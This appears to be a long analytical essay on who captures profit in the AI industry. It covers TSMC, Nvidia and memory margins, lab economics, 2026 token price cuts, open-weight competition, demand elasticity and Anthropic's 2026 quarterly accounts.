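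Nvidia's prices for networking equipment show the same difference. Nishball and colleagues surveyed cloud companies and found that a neocloud could pay twice as much for the same Nvidia switch as one of the largest cloud providers. The large providers have engineers who can build networks from other suppliers' parts, while neoclouds tend to prefer Nvidia's complete package.

| Business | Recent gross margin | Earlier gross margin | Main limit on competition |
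|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 66.4%, third quarter of 2026 | 59.5%, a year before | Years needed to match a new node |
| Memory makers | 86% at one company, mid-2026 | −9% at Micron, year to August 2023 | Shortage |
| Nvidia | About 75%, 2026 estimate | 57%, year to January 2023 | Faster chips, software and reserved supply |

### Why new chips are expensive and old ones aren't

Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University estimated in 2020 that TSMC charged about $17,000 for a wafer at 5 nanometers, then its newest node. A 7-nanometer wafer cost about $9,300, and one at 28 nanometers, a node from 2011, cost about $2,900. Newer wafers cost more to make, and buyers accept the higher price because the chips do more work with less electricity.

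Suppose an old chip costs $10 to buy and uses $10 of electricity over its life. A new chip does the work of two old ones but uses only as much electricity as one. Buying and running two old chips costs $40, so a buyer would pay up to $30 for the new chip. If the new chip costs $12 to make and only one company makes it, that company can earn up to $18 on each one. Once a competitor sells an equally good chip, the price can fall to $12.

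The next generation then doubles the work again, still for 10 of electricity. If it also sells for 12, it costs 22 to buy and run. The previous chip does half as much work, so its work is worth 11. Its electricity costs 10, so nobody will pay more than 1 for the chip. Its price has fallen far below its production cost, although it works as well as ever.

However, a new node sells at a high price long before it is highly profitable. TSMC expected the start of 2-nanometer production to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. The machines are new and expensive, and fewer of the chips on each wafer work in the early months. In the third quarter, the 2-nanometer share of wafer revenue rose from 3% to 8%, and the company's margin fell from 67.7% to 66.4%. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) gives the same explanation for the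 decline. The 3-nanometer node entered volume production at the end of 2022, but TSMC expected it to reach the company's average margin only in 2026, according to *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, StatementDog's transcript of an earlier call.

TSMC has much longer to recover its costs than a model developer does, because its nodes stay in use for years. Cars and household appliances still use chips made on nodes more than a decade old, and TSMC can convert some 5-nanometer machines to make 3-nanometer chips. Even so, Wei said that demand for older nodes was weak outside a few specialties such as image sensors and power management.

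### A profitable model and an unprofitable company

Amodei gave Dwarkesh Patel an example with numbers he stressed weren't Anthropic's. A lab spends $1 billion to train a model. The next year the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it has a gross margin of 75% and earns $2 billion over its life after training costs. But in that second year the lab also spends $10 billion to train the model's successor. Over the two years, the lab takes in $4 billion and spends $12 billion, a loss of $8 billion.

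The table extends the example by one year, assuming that every model earns four times its training cost and costs as much to run as to train. Figures are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Revenue | Running cost | Training of next model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 10 | −7 |
| 3, if training costs rise tenfold again | 40 | 10 | 100 | −70 |
| 3, if training costs stay level | 40 | 10 | 10 | +20 |

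The company's losses grow as long as training costs do, even though every model pays for itself. Amodei expects the increases to stop eventually, because compute is tripling each year and would otherwise outgrow the economy, even if AI raises economic growth to 10–20% a year, as he thinks it might. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is still growing fourfold a year.

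Patel objected that a lab can't treat the next model as optional. If it stopped training, he said, it would make a profit for two months and then lose its margin because it would no longer have the best model. Customers compare each model with the best alternative, so the labs earn money only while they keep improving.

Amodei disagreed, and replied with his comparison to cloud computing, where a few firms keep some margin without any of them being permanently ahead.

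His answer applies to the ordinary margin of an industry with few competitors, but not to the premium for having the best model. If models improve by 12 points a year on some test, a lab that is six months ahead leads by 6 points. If progress slows to 2 points a year, the same six months give it a lead of 1 point, and many customers won't pay extra for that. Developers would then depend on their differences from one another, and on customers finding it hard to leave, to avoid competing the way memory makers do.

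The model in Amodei's example earns a gross profit of $3 billion a year, or $250 million a month, so it needs four months to repay its training cost. If competitors drove its price down to its running cost after Patel's two months, it would recover only half of its training cost.

### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

The cost of reaching a given score on an AI test has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which summarises a study by the research group Epoch AI. The full study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), looks for the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date on five tests of maths, science and games of skill. The 13-fold figure is an average fall of 47% per quarter, compounded over a year.

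The cost of using an AI ability falls fastest when the ability is new, by 66% per quarter at first (75-fold a year) but by only 32% per quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for something new before competition and better technology bring the price down. That fits the comparison with chips, but their data cover prices, not profits. A lab whose running costs fell as quickly as its prices would keep its gross margin.

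Prices can also fall because a developer improves on its own models. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Within 18 months, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) concludes that open-weight models threaten the labs less than people suppose, because frontier developers are also making each level of ability cheaper. OpenAI could replace its old model before a rival did, but it still had to sell the same ability for a tiny fraction of the original price.

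The 13-fold figure averages results from very different tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier estimates ranging from about threefold a year on a hard maths competition to 1,000-fold for some levels of ability. Nils Lehr, commenting on the Epoch summary, pointed out that investors have paid for part of the fall in prices by covering AI companies' losses.

How long followers take to catch up is a more direct measure of a lead. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. In October 2025, Epoch also estimated that open-weight models of any size were on average about three months behind. Followers therefore match a given level of ability within months, whereas Intel had the 386 processor to itself for about six years.

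### The price ladder at Anthropic

A developer can respond by selling several models at once, as TSMC sells several nodes. Anthropic's highest list price in May 2026 was thirty times its lowest. The bottom row gives the price of an open-weight model for comparison.

| Model | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | $25 | $125 |
| Claude Opus, fast version | $30 | $150 |
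| Claude Opus | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Sonnet | $3 | $15 |
| Claude Haiku | $1 | $5 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | $0.95 | $4 |

Mythos was Anthropic's most capable model, while fast Opus gave the same answers as ordinary Opus more quickly, so customers were paying for speed as well as ability. Anthropic had also raised the price of its top model while making older levels of ability cheaper. It cut the price of Opus by two thirds in November 2025, from $15 and $75, and a few months later introduced Mythos at a higher price than Opus had ever had.

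Customers usually pay less than the list price for some of their tokens. When Nishball and colleagues use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the model reads about 300 tokens for every one it writes. More than 90% of what it reads is text it has already processed, which costs $0.50 per million tokens. At 90%, a job that writes 1 million tokens also reads 30 million new ones and rereads 270 million. The bill is $25 for the written tokens, $150 for the new ones and $135 for the reread ones, or $310 for 301 million tokens. That is $1.03 per million, close to Nishball and colleagues' estimate of 99 cents.

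### SemiAnalysis's case that profit has moved to the labs

Nishball and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argued in May 2026 that model developers had started to capture the profit from AI, which from 2023 to 2025 had gone to suppliers of chips, power and memory. The change came around December 2025, when AI agents became good enough to do long office and programming tasks. SemiAnalysis was spending on Claude at a rate of up to $10.95 million a year and reckoned that the work it got back was worth far more.

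SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% at the start of the year to over 70% by May. The estimate comes from a model of token prices, volumes and computing costs that SemiAnalysis built and sells to clients, not from Anthropic's accounts. The 38% figure is hard to reconcile with what the firm's founder, Dylan Patel, said in November 2025, which was that the margin was already above 60%. Either SemiAnalysis revised its estimate or the two figures measure different things. The direction of change is more believable than the exact percentages.

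The main cause, in their account, was that tokens became cheaper to produce. Better software alone increased the output of one type of Nvidia chip from about 1,000 to 14,000 tokens per second on an open model. With both in their best setups, a newer system produced about 17 times as many tokens per chip as Nvidia's older H100 but cost only about 70% more to own and run, so each token cost about a tenth as much on that test. Anthropic runs different models on a mixture of chips, so its saving will have been different.

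They gave two reasons why competition wouldn't take the gain away. Customers who want the best work will pay for the frontier model, and they saw little sign that Kimi K2.6 was holding down the price of Opus. They also expected the compute shortage to keep the labs from undercutting one another.

Later events have weakened the first reason a little. In August, Harvey moved part of its legal work to the newer Kimi K3, although it reportedly still needed Opus for the hardest tasks. Nishball and colleagues also wrote that agents had "permanently increased the market-clearing price per token", but the price fell sharply between March and September 2026, according to Ramp's data. Margins may still have risen, but not because of a permanent price increase.

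The shortage is real but hard to measure. Nishball and colleagues expected TSMC's 3-nanometer factories to run above their planned capacity in the second half of 2026. Wei predicted strong demand until about 2029 or 2030, possibly with a dip on the way. He told analysts that he believes each customer's forecast but that "all the truth together is not a truth", so TSMC checks whether its customers' data centres are being built. Better chips and systems are also getting more work out of the supply. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

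### If the suppliers raised their prices

The labs' gain also depends on Nvidia and TSMC charging less than they could. Nishball and colleagues call TSMC's restraint "a strategic error". They think Nvidia could raise the price of its Rubin systems by about 40% and still offer customers a better deal than they would expect from past improvements.

The estimate starts with the lowest rent that would justify buying the machines. To earn the return it gets on current systems, about 15.6% a year over five years, a neocloud has to charge at least $4.92 an hour for each Rubin chip. The upper limit is the most a customer would pay before it made more sense to rent the previous generation. For training work, that limit is $12.25 an hour, or $9.63 if customers expect computing to keep getting cheaper at roughly the usual rate.

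Suppose a lab rents Rubin chips at $4.92 an hour and has a gross margin of 70%, so it spends $30 on compute for every $100 of revenue. At $9.63 an hour, the same compute costs $59 and the margin falls to 41%, close to Anthropic's reported starting margin of 38%. At $12.25, the margin is 25%. The lab could pass some of the increase on to its customers, but much of the profit that SemiAnalysis attributes to the labs would move back down the supply chain to whoever raised the price.

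Nvidia has reasons to hold back on price. Nishball and colleagues mention the risks of antitrust action and of higher prices pushing customers towards other chips. Nvidia also wants AI companies to grow and buy more. TSMC similarly gives up some profit in a boom to keep its customers' trust and get steadier prices in a slump. These are sensible long-term policies, but the companies can change them. TSMC's margin has risen by about seven percentage points in a year without any dramatic price increase.

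Memory makers have shown much less restraint. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Nvidia paid about $8 per gigabyte for the memory in its Rubin systems in early 2026, and that the price could pass $13 by the end of the year. Nvidia may add its own markup when it resells that memory, which would raise what the labs pay for compute even if processor prices stay the same.

### Model methods spread faster than chip-making

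In 2019, TSMC began mass production with extreme ultraviolet light, which prints finer patterns on a chip. Intel did so in 2023, although both companies buy the machines from the same Dutch supplier, ASML. Besides having the machines, a manufacturer has to get hundreds of production steps to work together on millions of chips, and most of the knowledge of how to do this stays inside its factories.

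The equivalent gap in AI has been much shorter. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept most of the method secret. Four months later, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed similarly on several tests, along with its weights and a paper explaining how it was made. Researchers change employers, labs publish some of their work, and knowing that a method works saves a competitor many failed experiments.

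A rival can also use a model's answers to train its own, whereas a chip's buyer learns very little from it about how to manufacture another. Apple refined Siri's models on Gemini's answers in this way, a method called distillation. DeepSeek did the same with its own R1, using about 800,000 examples to train smaller open models. For one of these, distillation was easier and more effective than the trial-and-error training DeepSeek had used for R1. The distilled model solved 72.6% of the problems on a hard maths competition, compared with 47% for the same starting model trained by trial and error.

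Labs generally forbid customers to train competing models on the labs' model outputs, but the rule is hard to enforce. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation transfers only the abilities that the questions bring out. It also can't begin until the stronger model is available, so the original developer keeps at least a short lead.

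The labs can make copying harder by hiding a model's reasoning, blocking suspicious accounts or giving access only to customers they know. But legitimate users may want to see the reasoning, and restricting access reduces revenue during the months when the model has no equal. TSMC doesn't face this trade-off, because selling its chips widely doesn't help Samsung make them.

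## Railways, telecoms and airlines: industries that kept little of what they created

Narayanan and Kapur compared AI with six industries that needed enormous investment. In four of them (railways, electricity, telecoms and airlines), the companies that built the infrastructure mostly ended up with thin margins or went bankrupt, while their customers kept the benefit. Cloud computing and chip manufacturing were partial exceptions. In July 2026, they argued that selling model calls meets the conditions for ruinous competition even better than the older industries did. Investors had already compared AI labs with airlines. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *A Change in AI Strategy*, recalls a debate in early 2025 about whether labs would end up with the same high costs, low margins and interchangeable products.

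### What the builders earned

In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid fibre-optic cable because they believed internet traffic was exploding. WorldCom, one of the largest, spread the claim that traffic doubled every 100 days, or grew more than 12-fold a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T, found that it was roughly doubling each year. At that rate, traffic would have grown 128-fold in seven years, whereas Narayanan and Kapur put the growth in capacity over seven years at 186,000-fold.

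Sending more data through a cable already in the ground costs almost nothing, so the owners of unused cables accepted nearly any price. Telecom companies lost roughly $2 trillion of market value. Global Crossing listed $22.4 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and a Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. The cables stayed in use, and their new owners had paid so little that they could profit at prices that had ruined the builders.

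Airlines typically earn a net margin of 2–4%, or $6–12 on a $300 ticket. They can't store empty seats, and one more passenger adds little to the cost of a scheduled flight, so airlines have a reason to sell the last seats cheaply. Owners of AI chips have the same problem, because they can't save idle computing time and sell it later.

American railways did better at first. Narayanan and Kapur cite estimated returns of 15% a year on railway capital up to 1860, when demand exceeded capacity. But that figure includes indirect returns, so some of the gains probably went to the farmers and merchants who used the lines. As more track opened, competition cut margins and many railways went bankrupt.

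### Competition or regulation

Mihir Kshirsagar, Narayanan's colleague at Princeton, thinks regulation was the main reason that railway, electricity and telecom companies kept so little of the value they created. If he is right, these industries are a poor guide to AI, where no regulator sets the price of a token. Model developers could then earn high margins until governments intervened.

The history of American railways supports both explanations. Congress created a railway regulator in 1887 but didn't give it effective power over maximum rates until 1906. By the mid-1890s, companies that owned about a quarter of the country's track were bankrupt, so rate regulation can't have been the main cause of those bankruptcies. But after Congress removed most controls in 1980, the industry recovered, and Union Pacific had an operating margin of about 40% in 2024. The railways had also merged into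 a handful of companies by then, which makes it hard to separate the effect of deregulation from that of weaker competition.

Kshirsagar's explanation fits local telephone service, where regulators set prices for decades. It doesn't fit the long-distance fibre companies of the 1990s, which failed because they built too much. Airlines, which he doesn't list, don't support it either. US carriers have set their own fares since the early 1980s, and United, Delta and American have all filed for bankruptcy since then.

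### Five conditions for selling at cost

Because people disagree about the history, Narayanan and Kapur also rely on Bertrand competition, a theory that predicts identical products will sell at marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit). Economists call this a paradox because the theory predicts it with only two sellers, yet real companies usually avoid it. Narayanan and Kapur think model developers will struggle to avoid it because their models and costs are similar, none has a local monopoly, they can change prices freely without colluding, and customers can switch very easily.

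The similarity of models is the hardest condition to judge. The average frontier model stays on top for only 41 days, according to Tunguz. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, finds it very difficult to tell new models apart except by "subjective vibes". But if customers saw the models as identical, a developer that charged more would sell nothing. Roytburg reports that in early September 2026, American businesses were paying Anthropic about 90 cents per million tokens and OpenAI 48 cents. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at Ramp, which collected the data, told her that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power" but that its edge was wearing down.

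Vercel, which runs a gateway that sends software developers' requests to many companies' models, found a bigger difference. In July, Anthropic's models accounted for 29.8% of the gateway's tokens but more than 60% of spending, so customers spent at least three and a half times as much per token on them as on other model developers' models, on average. Some of this difference is because Anthropic's customers choose larger models, so not all of it is a premium for the same work.

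Similar costs matter because a developer with lower costs can undercut its rivals and still make money. In the earlier example, where demand is P = 10 − Q, if it costs one developer 2 to serve a call and its rivals 3, that developer can charge just under 3, win every customer, sell about 7 calls and make a profit of about 7. Narayanan and Kapur don't expect such a gap to last, because the labs have adopted each new research method at almost the same time. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that its Sol model rewrote some of the software used to run it, which helped cut the cost of serving Sol by 20%. That kind of advantage lasts only until other labs' models can do the same.

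A nineteenth-century farmer often had only one railway within reach, whereas a model developer can serve most of the world from the same data centres. China is a partial exception, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell there. Chinese developers still compete with one another, and Roytburg describes a brutal price war among DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others.

Limited capacity can also protect prices, as SemiAnalysis argues. But a shortage of chips doesn't guarantee a shortage of tokens, because better software and smaller models can produce more tokens from each chip. That is why prices fell sharply in 2026 even though chips were scarce.

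The freedom to change prices can also weaken Narayanan and Kapur's argument. Suppose three developers share a monopoly profit of 16 a week, so each earns 5.33. If one undercuts the others, it earns almost 16 in the first week. The others then match its price, the price falls to cost, and nobody makes a profit after that. The developer would have earned the same 16 in three weeks if it had left its price alone, so from the fourth week it is worse off. Bertrand's model leaves out this retaliation because, as Narayanan and Kapur note, it covers only one round of competition. They still consider collusion very unlikely, because models just behind the frontier compete fiercely for the same customers, and the price cuts of 2026 suggest they are right.

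Customers can change models quickly. A programmer can do it with a toggle in a coding tool or by changing one line in a request to OpenRouter. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models on Vercel's gateway, a service similar to OpenRouter, have a half-life of six weeks. At that rate, a model would keep about 5% of its traffic after six months. In *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026), Kharazian says that a new model can move billions of dollars of business spending from one developer to another within a month.

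But a customer can change models without changing developers. One who moves from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 still pays Anthropic, which has kept its majority of spending on Vercel's gateway in every month Vercel has measured. Companies that use a gateway also probably switch more than others, because they have chosen a product designed for switching. However, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* found no lock-in even among the heaviest users, who buy from several AI companies. Narayanan and Kapur themselves expect switching to get harder as the labs move from selling model calls into applications.

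### Between customers and suppliers

Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, agree that customers can switch instantly, and add that the labs have to buy from suppliers who "are each monopolists in their layer". They cite a SemiAnalysis projection that AI processors' share of TSMC's 3-nanometer output will rise from 9% in 2025 to 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. Airlines are in a similar position, because passengers compare fares and two companies make nearly all large passenger jets.

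The earlier example shows why this is such a bad position. A single developer took the whole profit of 16 from competing application firms. The same happens one layer down if a single supplier makes the compute for a call at a cost of 2 and sells it to competing developers. The supplier charges 6, and the developers earn nothing. If the supplier lowers its price to 4 and sells as much as the developers want, the developers pass the whole saving on to customers and still earn nothing.

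The developers do better if the supplier rations compute. If it charges 4 but sells only enough for 4 calls, customers bid the price of a call up to 6. The developers then earn (6 − 4) × 4 = 8, and so does the supplier. Garicano and Saa-Requejo say something like this is happening, because the true value of frontier compute is far above the contract price. They conclude that the profit goes to TSMC, the memory makers and Nvidia. But a buyer with a cheap contract keeps the difference between that value and the contract price, so rationing should also help any lab or cloud provider that signed one in time.

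"Monopolists" is also too strong a word for the three memory makers, or for Nvidia, which competes with Google's processors. But Garicano and Saa-Requejo's point about bargaining power holds without a strict monopoly, because a lab can replace its customers' favourite model much more quickly than it can find an alternative to TSMC.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo also worry that AI labs will have to spend whatever they earn on staying ahead. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. EMI, a British company, invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, and its engineer won a Nobel Prize for the work in 1979. By 1980 EMI needed a rescue because it had spent its scanner revenue on keeping its lead.

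Many customers may not need that lead. Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of a tax authority that wants to find fraud. Existing models can already compare its records and flag suspicious returns, but officials must justify each decision in law and defend it on appeal. A better model helps a little, but most of the work is reorganising the office around it. They therefore expect much of the profit to go to whoever does that reorganising.

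AI labs might keep more of the value they create if their models improved with use. Google beat Microsoft in search partly because more searches gave it more data, which improved its results and attracted more searches. Coding is one area where AI labs could benefit in the same way. But business customers usually bar labs from training on their data, so the most useful lessons stay with the customers.

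### The price cuts of 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, in June 2026 and cut its price by 80% on 30 July. GPT-6 Luna replaced it in September at roughly half the reduced price. The table gives list prices per million tokens from Woolf's timeline. The last column shows what the sample coding job from the previous section would cost. That job writes 1 million tokens, reads 30 million new ones and rereads 270 million.

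| Model | Date in 2026 | New tokens read | Tokens written | Tokens reread | Sample job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26 June | $1.00 | $6.00 | $0.10 | $63 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 July | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 | $13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | $5 | $30 | $0.50 | $315 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 August | $4 | $20 | $0.40 | $248 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | $2 | $10 | $0.10 | $97 |
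| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | $5 | $25 | $0.50 | $310 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | $4 | $20 | $0.20 | $194 |

The August price for Sol was a promotion that AWS said would be available until at least 21 November (*Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol*, 2026). On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other (Nolan, *What AI slowdown?*, 2026).

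Anthropic also cut the price of rereading by 75% on Fable, a more expensive model than Opus. Woolf estimates that this lowers the total cost of using Fable by 70–75%, but that would be true only if rereading made up nearly the whole bill. The cost of the sample job falls by a third, from $620 to about $418, because new and written tokens cost much more each than reread ones.

OpenAI attributes its July price cuts to efficiency. It reports a 20% saving on Sol's running cost and a gain of more than 15% in how efficiently Sol generates tokens, but neither comes close to the 80% cut in Luna's price. So OpenAI was earning a large margin on Luna before the cut, accepted a much smaller one afterwards, or found other big savings that it didn't itemise.

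In July, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and of its mid-range model, Terra, by 20%, but didn't cut the price of its best model, Sol. Competition seems to be part of the explanation. The cuts came three days after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, according to 许 in *AI交易裂缝扩大*, a Chinese report on the economics of AI. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheap Chinese models. Woolf points to OpenAI's own chart, on which Luna at its old price would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro. The uneven cuts are what one would expect if open-weight models were close substitutes for Luna but not yet for Sol.

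The average price that customers pay has also fallen. Silicon Data's index fell from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to below $1 in October, according to Phillips. Such averages can fall even when list prices don't change, because customers move to cheaper models or use tools that reread more text at a discount.

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in September, though it was still above its level at the start of July. Some companies had set cheaper models as the default for their staff. If frontier tokens cost $1.50 per million and others cost 50 cents, a shift from 53% to 45% would lower the average price from $1.03 to 95 cents, or by about 8%. Ramp measured a 41% fall from March to September, so price cuts and cheap rereading probably account for most of that fall.

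### Open-weight models as the outside option

An open-weight model gives customers a particularly good alternative to a frontier model, because competition among the companies that host it keeps its price near the cost of running it. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that such models limit what frontier developers can charge. They compare MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model that costs $1.15 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.6, which costs $25.

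Since customers paid the $25, the ceiling must be higher than the open model's price. A customer will pay that price plus the value of the better model's extra quality, much of which comes from avoiding the cost of failure. PitchBook (2026) compares models by their cost per completed task, using a task with 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens. At list prices, one attempt costs 48 cents on Opus 5.5 and about 1.2 cents on DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model.

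Suppose Opus succeeds 90% of the time and DeepSeek 60%, and an employee spends $3 worth of time checking each attempt. If the customer retries until one succeeds, the average cost is the cost of one attempt, including checking, divided by the success rate. That is $3.48 / 0.9 = $3.87 for Opus and $3.01 / 0.6 = $5.02 for DeepSeek. Anthropic could raise its price per attempt to about $1.52, or about three times the current price, before DeepSeek became cheaper.

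If DeepSeek's success rate improves to 80%, the most Anthropic can charge drops to 39 cents, which is below its current price. If software can check the answers for free, the limit is less than 2 cents even at the original success rates. PitchBook warns that this method makes cheap models look better than they are, because a model that misreads a task will often misread it again. A developer's pricing power still depends on how much better its model is and how expensive mistakes are, so it can be high for legal work and close to zero for sorting emails.

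Vercel's data fit this division. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that in August, open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but received only 14% of estimated spending. An open-weight token therefore cost about an eighth as much as a proprietary one. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the gateway's average price per token fell by 23.2% that month.

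Ramp's customers look very different from Vercel's. Only 6.4% of the businesses that paid for AI used a platform that provides open-weight models. Vercel serves people who build software, while Ramp covers a much wider range of American companies, many of which just buy subscriptions. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026), who tracks open models closely, calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise".

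Open-weight models can hold down prices without winning many customers, because a lab may cut its price to keep customers from leaving. In an earlier analysis, Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no visible damage to OpenAI's or Anthropic's adoption, and suggested that this was why the two labs hadn't made broad price cuts. They then made those cuts while open-weight adoption among Ramp's customers was still low. OpenAI has since hedged by agreeing with Baseten, a company that runs models for others, to resell open-weight models.

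### How much more customers buy when prices fall

Falling prices can raise or lower a developer's revenue, depending on the elasticity of demand. After a price cut, customers spend more in total if elasticity is above 1 and less if it is below 1. Investors who expect total spending to rise often cite the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

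Tunguz writes that token use has risen 50% since July while prices have fallen 41%. Spending would therefore have fallen by about 11.5% (1.50 × 0.59 = 0.885). Economists usually calculate elasticity with logarithms for changes this large, which gives ln(1.50) / −ln(0.59) = 0.77.

But the two figures cover different periods. Tunguz counts tokens from July, while Ramp measured the 41% price fall from a peak in March. The calculation leaves out any growth in use between March and July, so total spending could easily have risen. Tunguz also notes that the heaviest spenders cut their AI budgets by 9.7% in August. Ramp warned at the time that many engineers take holidays in August, and by October spending in that group was growing again.

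Ramp's later figures match better. Phillips reports that business spending on tokens was flat in August and September while use kept rising, which suggests an elasticity near 1. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that the average price fell 21% over the following month and AI spending rose 1.65%. Token use must therefore have risen about 29%, which gives an elasticity of 1.07.

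That estimate is probably too high, because businesses would have used more AI even without a price cut. If use would have grown by 10% anyway, lower prices account for an increase of only about 17%, and the elasticity is 0.67. The total spending figure also includes subscriptions, not just tokens.

Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and colleagues reached a similar result in 2025 with data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure. They estimated short-run elasticities just above 1 and concluded that there was limited room for a Jevons effect. To the extent that their estimate reflects changes in the prices of individual models, it also counts against the argument that models are commodities. If models were interchangeable, a model that became slightly cheaper than its rivals would attract nearly all their customers, so its elasticity would be very high.

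Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, is more pessimistic. 许 quotes him describing the demand curve for computing as flat and very sensitive to price. That means demand is highly elastic, so lower prices should have raised spending a lot. Ramp's flat spending suggests an elasticity closer to 1.

At an elasticity of exactly 1, profit depends on the cost of serving the extra use. Suppose a developer earns $100 in revenue and spends $40 on serving customers. It cuts its price by 41%, and customers buy 69% more tokens, so revenue stays at $100. If the cost per token doesn't change, serving them costs $68 and the gross profit falls from $60 to $32. To keep its gross profit at $60, the developer has to cut its cost per token by 41% as well.

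Elasticity may be higher over several years, since companies need time to find new uses and reorganise work. Customer service teams accounted for 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8% in June. But Kharazian expects that work to rely on cheaper, faster models, so it may increase token use much more than the labs' profits. He also expects SpaceXAI to put more pressure on prices. By October, 6.3% of Ramp's businesses were paying SpaceXAI, up 2.2 percentage points in a month.

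### Recovering $4–8 trillion

Narayanan and Kapur get their figure of $16–32 trillion in annual revenue by spreading the $4–8 trillion of investment over five years and dividing the yearly amount by a 5% net margin.

The calculation seems to count the investment twice. Companies subtract depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over its life, before reporting net profit. Suppose an airline pays $100 million for a plane, counts $5 million a year as depreciation for twenty years, and reports a net profit of $1 million a year. It collects $6 million a year from the plane before depreciation, or $120 million in total, so it recovers the price and makes $20 million. Narayanan and Kapur's method implies that the airline would need a net profit of $5 million a year just to recover the price.

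If the AI industry writes off $4 trillion over five years, its costs already include $0.8 trillion a year of depreciation, so it recovers the investment even with zero net profit. Its investors, however, earn no return. A 10% annual return would require about $1.06 trillion a year, made up of $0.8 trillion in depreciation and $0.26 trillion in net profit. At a 5% net margin, that takes about $5 trillion of annual revenue, or $10 trillion for the larger investment. Both are about a third of the original figures.

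Narayanan and Kapur could mean a margin of 5% before depreciation, which would make their arithmetic right. But then their comparison with airlines would be wrong, because an airline's net margin of 2–4% is calculated after deducting the cost of its planes.

Even the lower figures depend heavily on the assumed margin. At $5 trillion of revenue and a 5% net margin, the industry would have about $4 trillion a year of costs other than depreciation, such as staff, electricity and marketing. If those costs were half of revenue instead, about $2 trillion of annual revenue would be enough to recover $4 trillion with a 10% return, and about $4 trillion would be enough to recover $8 trillion. The net margin would then be about 12%.

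## Anthropic's accounts: how a dollar of AI spending is divided

Until October 2026, most figures for model developers' margins were outsiders' estimates. Anthropic then filed a prospectus to sell shares on the Nasdaq, and on 2 November it amended the filing to add its third-quarter results. The 2026 figures are unaudited, but they are the company's own. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 alone exceeded its revenue for all of 2025.

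### Revenue, compute and operating result

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Sacra's *Anthropic* puts compute and infrastructure expense at $9.86 billion for the quarter and $18.81 billion for the first nine months. The table is in billions of dollars. Its compute figures for the first two quarters are approximate because they are derived from the nine-month total and the second-quarter ratio.

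| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Other operating costs | Operating result | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.73 | 3.4 | 3.0 | −1.67 | 1.40 |
| Second | 11.56 | 5.6 | 5.0 | +0.97 | 2.08 |
| Third | 16.96 | 9.86 | 7.7 | −0.57 | 1.72 |

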